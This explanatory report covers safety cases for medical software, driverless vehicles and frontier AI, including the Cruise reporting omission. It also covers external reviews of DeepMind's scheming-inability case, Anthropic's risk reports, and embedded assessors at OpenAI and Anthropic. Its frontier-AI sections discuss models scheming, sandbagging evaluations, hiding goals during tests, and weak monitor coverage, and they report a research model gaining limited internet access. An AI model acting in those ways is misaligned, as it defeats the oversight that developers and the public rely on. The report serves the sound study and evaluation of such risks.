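A maker that improves its software every few months can't easily file a new application each time. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then release any update the plan covers without a new application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024). The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and a revised version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. The guidance applies to all three routes to market (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

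A predetermined change control plan has three parts: the planned modifications, the method for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The maker of the kidney model would need to include all three if it wanted to sell the model in the United States with such a plan.

- **Modification.** The maker will retrain the model so that it can read PNG images as well as JPEGs.
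- **Method.** Before release, the new version must find at least 95% of the obstructed kidneys in a set of images from hospitals that supplied no training data, and flag no more of the healthy ones than the version the FDA cleared.
- **Impact.** Retraining could make the model worse on JPEGs, so the test set must contain both formats, and each must pass separately.

If the new version fails, the maker can't release it under the plan. If the maker decides to sell the model for adults instead of infants, the maker has to go back to the FDA, because the plan doesn't cover new uses.

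The second part provides most of the protection. If the test set has only 40 obstructed kidneys, a model with a true detection rate of 90% still has a 22% chance of meeting the 95% threshold. With 400, its chance is below one in 1,000. The maker should compare each update with the version that the FDA cleared, because small losses can add up across updates, as they can across predicates. The law similarly allows competitors to use a device as a predicate only in the form it had before any changes under its plan.

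A change control plan suits updates that the maker can describe beforehand. It helps less with a product built on another company's language model. The supplier of the hospital group's assistant could write down the tests each new model has to pass, but it could hardly list what each new model would do differently.

### Two safety cases for one note-writer

In Britain, the first question is whether a product is a medical device, which depends mostly on what the supplier says it is for. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance that the medicines regulator published on 29 July, gives nine examples. A scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to check and edit is not a medical device, even if it adds existing information from the patient's record. If the scribe suggests diagnoses, it is a device, even with a disclaimer on the screen. Two products can run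 identical software and only one be a device, if its supplier advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

Going by these examples, the hospital group's assistant isn't a medical device. An "insights" button in the next version would make it one, and if the product then fell into Class IIa or above, an outside body would have to certify it. Few suppliers regard themselves as device makers. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* counted 118 AI scribes on sale to British clinicians in November 2025. The suppliers of nine explicitly claimed that their products were devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class. The count predates the MHRA's guidance, so it can't show how many of the other 109 would qualify as devices under that guidance.

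The NHS safety standards apply in either case. DCB0129 requires the supplier to identify the hazards in its product, reduce them and set out the evidence in a safety case. DCB0160 requires the same of the hospital for its own use of the product. A supplier can use one safety case for all its customers, but each hospital has to write its own because clinics, networks and staff differ between hospitals. In both organisations, a clinical safety officer, who is a clinician trained in clinical safety, has to carry out the assessment.

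The missing penicillin allergy shows why the NHS wants safety cases from both the supplier and the hospital. The supplier's safety case should have dealt with the design fault that let the assistant write "no known allergies" when its request for the allergy list timed out. A sensible safeguard would make the draft read "allergy list unavailable" and block approval until the clinician completes the entry. The supplier can't know how often requests time out on the hospital's network, so the hospital's safety case should cover that, along with what clinicians should do when it happens and who monitors the failure rate. If the hospital had copied the supplier's hazard log without testing its own connection, its documents would have been complete but the accident would still have happened.

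The group's assurance case already contains much of what DCB0160 requires, including the hazard log, the audit of drafts and the planted-error tests. The group would still need to name its clinical safety officer, plan how it will stop using the assistant, and set up a route for reporting safety concerns. NHS England tells hospitals to report these through their local incident systems, which feed a national database. If the product is a medical device, its maker must report serious incidents to the MHRA, and the hospital should report its own concerns there too.

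Nobody outside the group has to approve any of this before the assistant goes live. The group keeps its safety case in its own records, and no national body routinely collects such cases or checks that they exist.

### How many NHS tools have safety cases

In early 2025, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to all 239 NHS trusts and regional boards in England for their study, *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*. Of the 204 that replied, 178 could say how many digital tools they used. The total was 14,747, counting a product once for each organisation that used it.

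| Safety cases on record | Deployments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's and hospital's | 1,612 of 9,292 | 17.3% |
| Supplier's only | 746 of 8,560 | 8.7% |
| Hospital's only | 415 of 9,014 | 4.6% |
| Neither | 5,982 of 8,536 | 70.1% |

The totals differ because some organisations did not answer every question. In the typical trust, about a quarter of tools had both safety cases, which is the source of the BCS slide's "three in four". Thirteen organisations reported having both for every tool they used. The largest of these had 50 tools, so full compliance is possible with a moderate number of tools.

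The study's headline figure of more than 10,000 tools with no assurance is extrapolated from the 5,982 that organisations reported. Trusts also differed in what they counted. Some listed three tools, others more than 1,000, and one counted only its five main record systems. Oskrochi and colleagues think the real gap is wider, since a trust that overlooks a tool is unlikely to have a safety case for it. Two of the four researchers disclose that they earn money from clinical safety services, which is a reason to read their recommendations with some care, although the counts came from the hospitals.

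A missing safety case doesn't mean a tool is dangerous, and the researchers didn't assess the quality of the existing safety cases. They know of some that were lightly edited templates and others that one hospital had copied in full from another. Still, the figures should worry the hospital group's executive. If the group's neighbours say they already use the same assistant safely, there is a good chance they have no documents to support that claim.

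Much of the backlog consists of old software. A council of clinical safety officers argued in 2024 that systems which have run for years without trouble probably carry less risk. People made the same argument about the Nimrod aircraft. Oskrochi and colleagues answer the council with cases in which nobody noticed the trouble. A coding error in QRISK2, a calculator that estimates patients' risk of heart disease, went unaddressed for seven years and affected more than 260,000 people. A fault in the national breast screening system lasted nine years and affected 122,000 women. Years without reported trouble are some evidence that a system is free of obvious failures, but very little evidence that it is free of errors such as a wrong number in a record that looks normal.

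Hospitals mostly lack the staff to do better. In a follow-up that BMJ Group described in August 2026, the same researchers found that trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time-equivalent clinical safety officers. With about 107 tools per trust, each full-time officer would be responsible for about 82 and have fewer than three working days a year for each. That estimate is generous, because most officers do the job alongside another one. Their training typically takes nine to 12 hours. Three days might be enough to update the file on an appointment-booking system, but not to test whether clinicians in 50 clinics are still reading their drafts.

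NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that NHS bodies must only "have regard to" the current versions, which is a weaker duty than the word "mandatory" suggests. Parliament has since strengthened the law to "must comply", from July 2025, and in February 2026 widened it so that it can also bind suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers in future versions of the standards, and its consultation on them closed on 11 September 2026. Participants in its focus groups wanted to keep the standards compulsory, add requirements for AI and have someone check compliance. The group should write its safety case as if the stronger duty already applied, because a patient's lawyer would ask for the safety case in a negligence claim under either duty.

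### Safety cases for driverless vehicles

Vehicle regulators have traditionally relied on fixed tests, such as measuring how far a car takes to stop from a given speed. These tests suit brakes, which behave much the same on the track and on the road, better than software that has to deal with anything on a street. If Waymo had taken a track test with a stopped school bus in July 2025, a regulator would have learned little from it about the fleet that autumn, because a later software release introduced a fault in how the cars handled stopped school buses.

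On 24 June 2026 the vehicle standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose members include countries well beyond Europe, adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), written about the draft, explains that the rules set no single performance figure that every vehicle must reach. The manufacturer has to make a safety case that its system poses no unreasonable risk, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) puts it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the manufacturer must also:

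- run a safety management system, which covers how the company itself finds and handles risks;
- test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads;
- monitor the vehicles after release and report what it finds.

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* notes that the forum adopted two texts, a global technical regulation and UN Regulation No. 185. They belong to different treaties. Countries that apply UN Regulations, including Britain, Japan and the EU's members, have an authority approve each type of vehicle before sale, and they recognise one another's approvals. The global technical regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles without advance approval. Each of those countries still has to turn the text into national rules. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave late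 July 2026 as the date of entry into force, but a manufacturer should check the position in each country where it wants to sell.

California decides which driverless cars may use its roads, and it tightened its rules on 28 April 2026. The new rules also allow driverless lorries, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy. Automotive Fleet reports that each stage of testing requires 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and that the company must prepare a structured safety case covering its hardware, software and operations. Robotaxi companies also need permits from the Public Utilities Commission, whose requirements haven't changed, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules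 Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

A 50,000-mile test stage can't establish much about how often a car crashes. On Waymo's figures, human drivers in its cities would have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.2 in 50,000. A car five times as dangerous as a human driver would still have about a 39% chance of finishing the stage without an injury crash. Engineers can use the mileage to find common problems, but the rest of the argument for safety has to come from the safety case.

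California police can also now send a manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car commits a moving violation. These notices could cover offences that crash counts leave out, such as Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for driverless vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison. There is no crash rate for careful drivers to measure against, so a company will have to argue that it meets the standard using simulations, near misses and expert judgement. Each authorised vehicle will have one company legally responsible for how it drives. The Act makes it a crime for that company to withhold safety information from the authorities or to give them false or misleading safety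 information. The government has planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027, after earlier pilots.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors didn't detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. Pulling over after a collision is normally a safeguard because it gets the car out of traffic, but here it was dangerous because it relied on an unstated assumption that the car would detect anyone trapped beneath it.

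*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, describes the day after the crash. In a morning video call with NHTSA, Cruise employees summarised the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. That afternoon, the company filed a written report that also left out the dragging, although the report had to describe events before, during and after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but it didn't correct the report or mention the dragging in a second report ten days after the crash.

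The regulator had the footage within a day, but it also had a written account that contradicted the footage. Anyone who relied on the written account to count injuries by cause, or to decide which crashes to investigate first, would have recorded that the car hit a pedestrian and stopped.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. By January 2024 the Justice Department was investigating (Liedtke, 2024, *GM facing Justice Department investigation*). NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million that September for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). In November Cruise admitted to filing a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a further $500,000. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years while the company ran a safety compliance programme and reported on it annually.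 They gave Cruise credit for investigating itself and publishing its findings. The fines totalled $2 million, a small sum for General Motors. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

A human driver had started the accident, and regulators might have let Cruise keep operating after a fix if it had described the whole event immediately. The omission made every earlier report weaker evidence, because regulators had to wonder what else Cruise had left out. Omissions weaken evidence in the same way under regimes with less scrutiny, because an EU authority that opens a self-assessed technical file, or a court that reads a hospital's safety case, mostly sees what the author chose to include.

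After the allergy incident, a project team under pressure might report a "transcription error" and leave out the request that timed out. Every word could be defensible, but other hospitals with the same software would not learn of the fault. To make such omissions less likely, the hospital group should have somebody outside the project compare each incident report with the audit trail before submission. The group should also send a correction whenever later evidence changes the account.

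## Safety cases from frontier AI developers, and what outside reviewers found

Cruise could leave the dragging out of its crash report because it wrote the report itself. Developers of frontier models have even more freedom, because no American or European regulator has to approve a model before its release. The developer writes the argument that the model is safe, picks the evidence and usually decides whether it is good enough. In 2026 several outside groups checked such arguments, and some have begun to work inside the companies.

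### Three arguments for safety

To show that a new model won't sabotage the company's own computers, a developer can argue that the model isn't capable of sabotage, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out these arguments in 2024, along with a fourth for far more powerful systems, which would rely on the judgement of trusted AI advisers. Later that year, in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues urged governments to encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and to consider using them to judge compliance with future rules.

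Inability is the simplest of these to test. If a model fails a wide range of hacking tasks, even with good tools and many attempts, it probably can't carry out a sophisticated cyberattack. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024), from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a template for this kind of argument. Hong and colleagues' trial, in which AI made no clear difference to novices' laboratory work, is also evidence of inability. Every developer is trying to build more capable models, and an inability argument for one model doesn't cover a more capable successor.

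A safety argument based on safeguards can cover a model that is capable of harm, but it needs evidence about people as well as software. Suppose monitoring catches 99% of sabotage attempts. If nobody acts on the alerts, a model that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If staff shut the model down at the first alert, the chance is 1%. A developer who reports only the detection rate leaves out the most important evidence, which is how staff respond to alerts.

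If a model is capable of causing harm and its safeguards might fail, the developer has to argue that the model wouldn't try to. The evidence for this comes from the model's training and behaviour. It is the hardest evidence to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during tests.

### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument for the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their top claim is that the model, as the company uses it internally, can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. They therefore don't have to prove that the model's goals are good, which is much harder.

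According to the argument's theory of scheming, a model could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of the setting it is running in. If so, the developer only has to show that the model lacks one of these abilities. DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on tasks that stand in for each ability, and concluded from its poor results that it lacked what it would need to cause such harm.

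Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor is 80% sure that the model lacks the stealth and 80% sure that it lacks the awareness. If these judgements are independent, the assessor can be 96% sure that the model lacks at least one of the two abilities. But a model that deliberately did badly could spoil both sets of tests at once, and then the figure would stay close to 80%. The theory matters even more, because if the assessor is only 70% sure that severe harm requires both abilities, the argument can't support more than 70% confidence, however good the test results are.

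### Six reviewers, three months

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside attempt to find flaws in this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield had helped to invent. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns. The team then worked out how the model could cause harm, looked for defeaters at every step and wrote three counter-cases. DeepMind clarified its top claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end.

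The reviewers had trouble with the top claim because DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". In other work, the company had described it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide which incidents qualify. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

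They also could not tell which system the claim covered. DeepMind didn't specify whether it meant a language model on its own or the more capable combination of that model with tools, long-term memory and software that lets it work for hours. "Internal deployment" was just as vague, and might mean a few research teams at DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android, Chrome and Gmail. It was also unclear whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on deployment, or whether it was only a research exercise.

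These complaints matter because they affect how much evidence is enough. A model that helps ten researchers summarise papers needs much less assurance than one that edits a browser's code. DeepMind also did not clearly state the conditions under which its safety case would expire, although it was working to improve many of the abilities whose absence made the model safe.

DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those humans to cause such harm. Barrett and colleagues next challenged this reasoning by looking for people who had caused great damage without any stealth.

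- On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. It cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone.
- On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

In both the Knight Capital and CrowdStrike cases, somebody had access to a powerful system and the usual checks failed. Knight Capital is a weaker example than the reviewers suggest, since its $460 million loss falls short of their own $1 billion threshold. The CrowdStrike losses were well above it. Both cases were accidents, while DeepMind's claim is about deliberate, hidden action, but they still count against the theory. If one careless change can pass the checks and do billions of dollars of damage, a deliberately harmful change that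 looks careless might pass them too.

DeepMind supported its premise about human employees with little more than a short paragraph of analogy. The reviewers judged that the publications DeepMind cited on situational awareness show that it matters for safety, but not that a model needs DeepMind's "basic" level of it to cause severe harm.

The reviewers found the test results more convincing. The results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the stealth to cause harm in real use. The reviewers reached the same conclusions about situational awareness. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The reviewers also tried scoring the strength of the evidence, but left the scores out of their main findings because the scores depended too much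 on personal judgement.

One of their counter-cases is that human oversight is weaker for AI systems than for employees, because AI systems work faster and produce more than people can read, and copies of a model may all make the same mistake. For example, Anthropic's public figures show that its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of its AI agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of them (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*). Another is that DeepMind tested the product but offered no evidence about the organisation, while aviation and medical regulators expect evidence about both.

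The review also has limits. Barrett and colleagues held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, which DeepMind may never have intended it to meet. Their paper is dated April 2026, ten months after the model card they examined, so it came too late to affect the original release. They also think closer contact with DeepMind would have saved time, because they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing definitions instead of spending weeks reconstructing them. They praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and an unusually clear argument, and regard the gaps as typical of the field.

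### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's longer *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines all three arguments. It bases its assessment of misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developer did not intend) on eight claims.

| Type of argument | Anthropic's claims |
|---|---|
| Inability | 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. |
| The model wouldn't try | 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low. 3. Severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely. 4. Expected harm from unnoticed severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low. |
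| Safeguards | 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known misalignment, and from the unnoticed kind that appears only in some contexts. 6. They are somewhat likely to prevent it if unnoticed misalignment affects everything. |
| Other | 7. The analysis of possible threats is sufficient. 8. The risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low. |

The safeguards are weakest in the worst case, where Anthropic rates them only "somewhat likely" to work, so the argument there depends heavily on the third claim. Anthropic supports that claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. On two of these grounds, it calls hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate pieces of evidence can make a strong case together only if the same error wouldn't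 undermine several of them. A model that hid its goals well could look fine in the tests, and its predecessors could have looked fine for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert abilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes.

The nonprofit evaluator METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. Its two reviews in autumn 2026 show how much the terms of access matter.

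Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. Still, reviewers who see only the report can check its reasoning but have to take the underlying facts on trust.

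METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. For this review, METR saw a private version of the report and a great deal of other unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it disagreed about Anthropic's early warning threshold, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed it. The disagreement matters because such a threshold is meant to prompt action before the risk becomes high.

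The public can check little of this. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of which evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. METR had seen far more evidence by November than in October, when it had seen little but published everything it wrote.

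### OpenAI's reviews of its own training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that a company should have to write structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Eight days before publishing the paper, it had paused the training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

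*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training work. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety argument, estimates the risk separately, and presents both in a dissent report. The training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the argument, and any of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority safety alert. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security vulnerability, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

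The dissent report is in effect a counter-case, but its author and all the leaders with a veto work for OpenAI. Under the guidelines, auditors would also get enough access to verify the safety argument, and the company's oversight bodies could see the documents.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes two required reviews, one before a model moves from research to use by the company's own staff and another before release. These reviews work like the gates in the hospital group's rollout. The risks differ at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment, running models in closed environments. When staff use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, the company also has to guard against misuse by millions of customers.

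### What California and the EU ask for

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents. In the EU, developers can voluntarily follow the code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. The code calls for developers to write a safety and security framework and publish a summary of it.

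On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a single document for both, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Unlike DeepMind, OpenAI defines severe harm. Its definition includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to at least $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An accident that killed 60 people would count under this definition but not under the one Barrett and colleagues chose, so readers need to check what each company means by "severe" before comparing two companies' claims.

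OpenAI covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. It sorts models into three tiers for each risk except manipulation. A model is in the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives meaningful help to novices with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon. It is in the third if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new weapon, or can run the whole process without people. OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory, and has not yet decided how to assess manipulation.

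Before release, OpenAI runs tests to check whether a model might have reached a higher tier. It treats a model's test results as a minimum, because better tools or prompts may bring out more ability later. Where it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has sometimes assumed that the model had. If OpenAI accepts the remaining risk, it must write down why, along with foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Barrett and colleagues had looked for this in DeepMind's case.

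The final decision is still a "holistic judgment", and the framework does not state the highest probability of disaster OpenAI would accept. The framework describes a procedure, so outsiders can use it to judge whether OpenAI's rules are sensible, but they need the written justification for a particular model to judge how well the company followed them.

### The White House accord and embedded assessors

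Several American companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

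Anthropic and OpenAI had already given some outside reviewers internal access. A Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would get company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team. A month later OpenAI named four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects most of their terms, and two of the groups published their own accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

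| Assessor | Task | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Analyse risk, with access close to an employee's | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people examine for four months whether models try to undermine their developers' controls | OpenAI can redact confidential information; Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
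| METR at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Check for six weeks how good OpenAI's alignment tests are | No results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study models' internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

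Outside reviewers with this much access can find faults that readers of a published report could not. Earlier in the year, two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR reported that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. The company now monitors every such run for its strongest models. Before the test, a safety argument based on safeguards could have looked sound while leaving out a large part of what the models were doing.

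### Disputes over access

The argument for deep access is that many dangers arise long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites that year's Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, which arose too early in development for any test of the finished model to have caught it. Risk also depends on a company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and outsiders can't test these procedures through a customer account.

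Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make: training did not reward a model for undermining its developers, strong tests can't provoke it to do so, it has never tried during internal use, and people would notice if its reasoning turned toward doing so. In its announcement, OpenAI gave Apollo these four claims to assess.

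By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing in public. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access and objected to Apollo's attempt to influence an ongoing discussion. Nightingale, a nonprofit safety group, judged the access insufficient for the claims Apollo was supposed to assess. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports the group's concern that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

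If Meinke's description is right, Nightingale's conclusion follows. Records from part of one training run could help support the claim about what training rewarded, but not the claim that the model never misbehaved in internal use, because they contain nothing about how staff later used it. Readers could easily mistake a favorable report on such a narrow scope for a favorable assessment of the whole company.

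OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz argues that the pilot falls short of this, though he welcomes it and thinks OpenAI chose good assessors. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which may be as useful to readers as the findings.

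### Redaction, independence and skill

Companies have good reasons to redact some evidence. Details of how a model speeds up research could help a competitor with weaker safeguards, and security details could help a thief. Barrett and colleagues accept this, but want developers to disclose that hidden evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers. METR's table of redacted evidence does part of this. Transluce will also give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body with authority over the company will see any findings withheld from the public. Apollo's terms forbid OpenAI to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, although an outsider would struggle to tell if OpenAI had done so.

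Independence is harder to secure by contract. OpenAI chose its assessors, and it must approve each member of Transluce's team. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, which removes one source of pressure. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like a contractor's. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

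People also move between the assessors and the companies. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI, where he worked on alignment tests. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired him with Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety case programme. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three deny leaking to the press and warn that the dismissals have made colleagues afraid to work openly with outside experts. The letter gives one side of the dispute. But fear among staff would weaken a review even if the contract stayed the same, because an embedded assessor depends on employees to point out what to look at. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treats the firings as evidence against leaving oversight to the companies.

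In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that better contracts would be enough. He considers a scheme in which auditors could halt a company's development until it produced a convincing safety case. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to approve. The company would then carry on as before, with the auditors' approval. He would rather limit AI research directly, for example by restricting the computing power that companies use for it, while scientists develop better ways to assess risk.

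This is close to Greenblatt's worry that companies will write bad safety cases and proceed anyway, and DeepMind's vague definitions give it some support. But METR contradicted Anthropic about a threshold, and Apollo criticised OpenAI within three weeks of starting, which captured auditors would be unlikely to do. Neither had the power to stop anything. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, but its published terms don't let it block a model. An auditor who could block one would face much more of the pressure Westover describes.

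Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and listing the conditions it will work in. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student in York's safety research community, argues that with highly capable AI these steps quickly run into unsolved scientific problems. Those problems may excuse some of the gaps in DeepMind's case, but they don't excuse all of them, since a company can list which of its teams use a model, and with what tools, without any new science.

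Few people are qualified to do this work. Barrett and colleagues recommend a team that combines safety engineering, machine learning, AI testing and governance, but some members of their own team had never worked on a safety case. One round of review took them four person-months. METR is already embedded at Anthropic and assessing OpenAI, and four more companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of December. OpenAI has argued that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models itself. Britain has a government body with that expertise, the AI Security Institute. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not want to impose requirements, but warns that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks.

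Under the White House timetable, the companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due. An auditor who starts on time will therefore have to decide what counts as adequate, or agree on that with the company paying for the audit.

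## Evidence that a deployment is lawful

Outside reviewers can help an organisation decide whether a system is safe enough, but courts and regulators decide whether its use is lawful. They can find a deployment unlawful even if nobody has shown that it caused harm, as the Court of Appeal did in 2020 when it ruled on South Wales Police's trial of live facial recognition.

### Turning legal duties into claims

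To show that the note-writing assistant is lawful, the hospital group needs a separate claim, with its own evidence, for each legal duty.

| Duty | Claim about the note-writing assistant | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The law allows the group to record consultations and draft notes from them | A written decision naming the legal ground for each use, including any use of recordings to train the supplier's software |
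| Necessity and proportionality | No less intrusive method would do the job, and the benefits justify the intrusion | Time saved per consultation; a comparison with dictating notes after the patient leaves |
| Non-discrimination | The notes are about as accurate for every group of patients | Error rates by accent, sex, disability and use of an interpreter |
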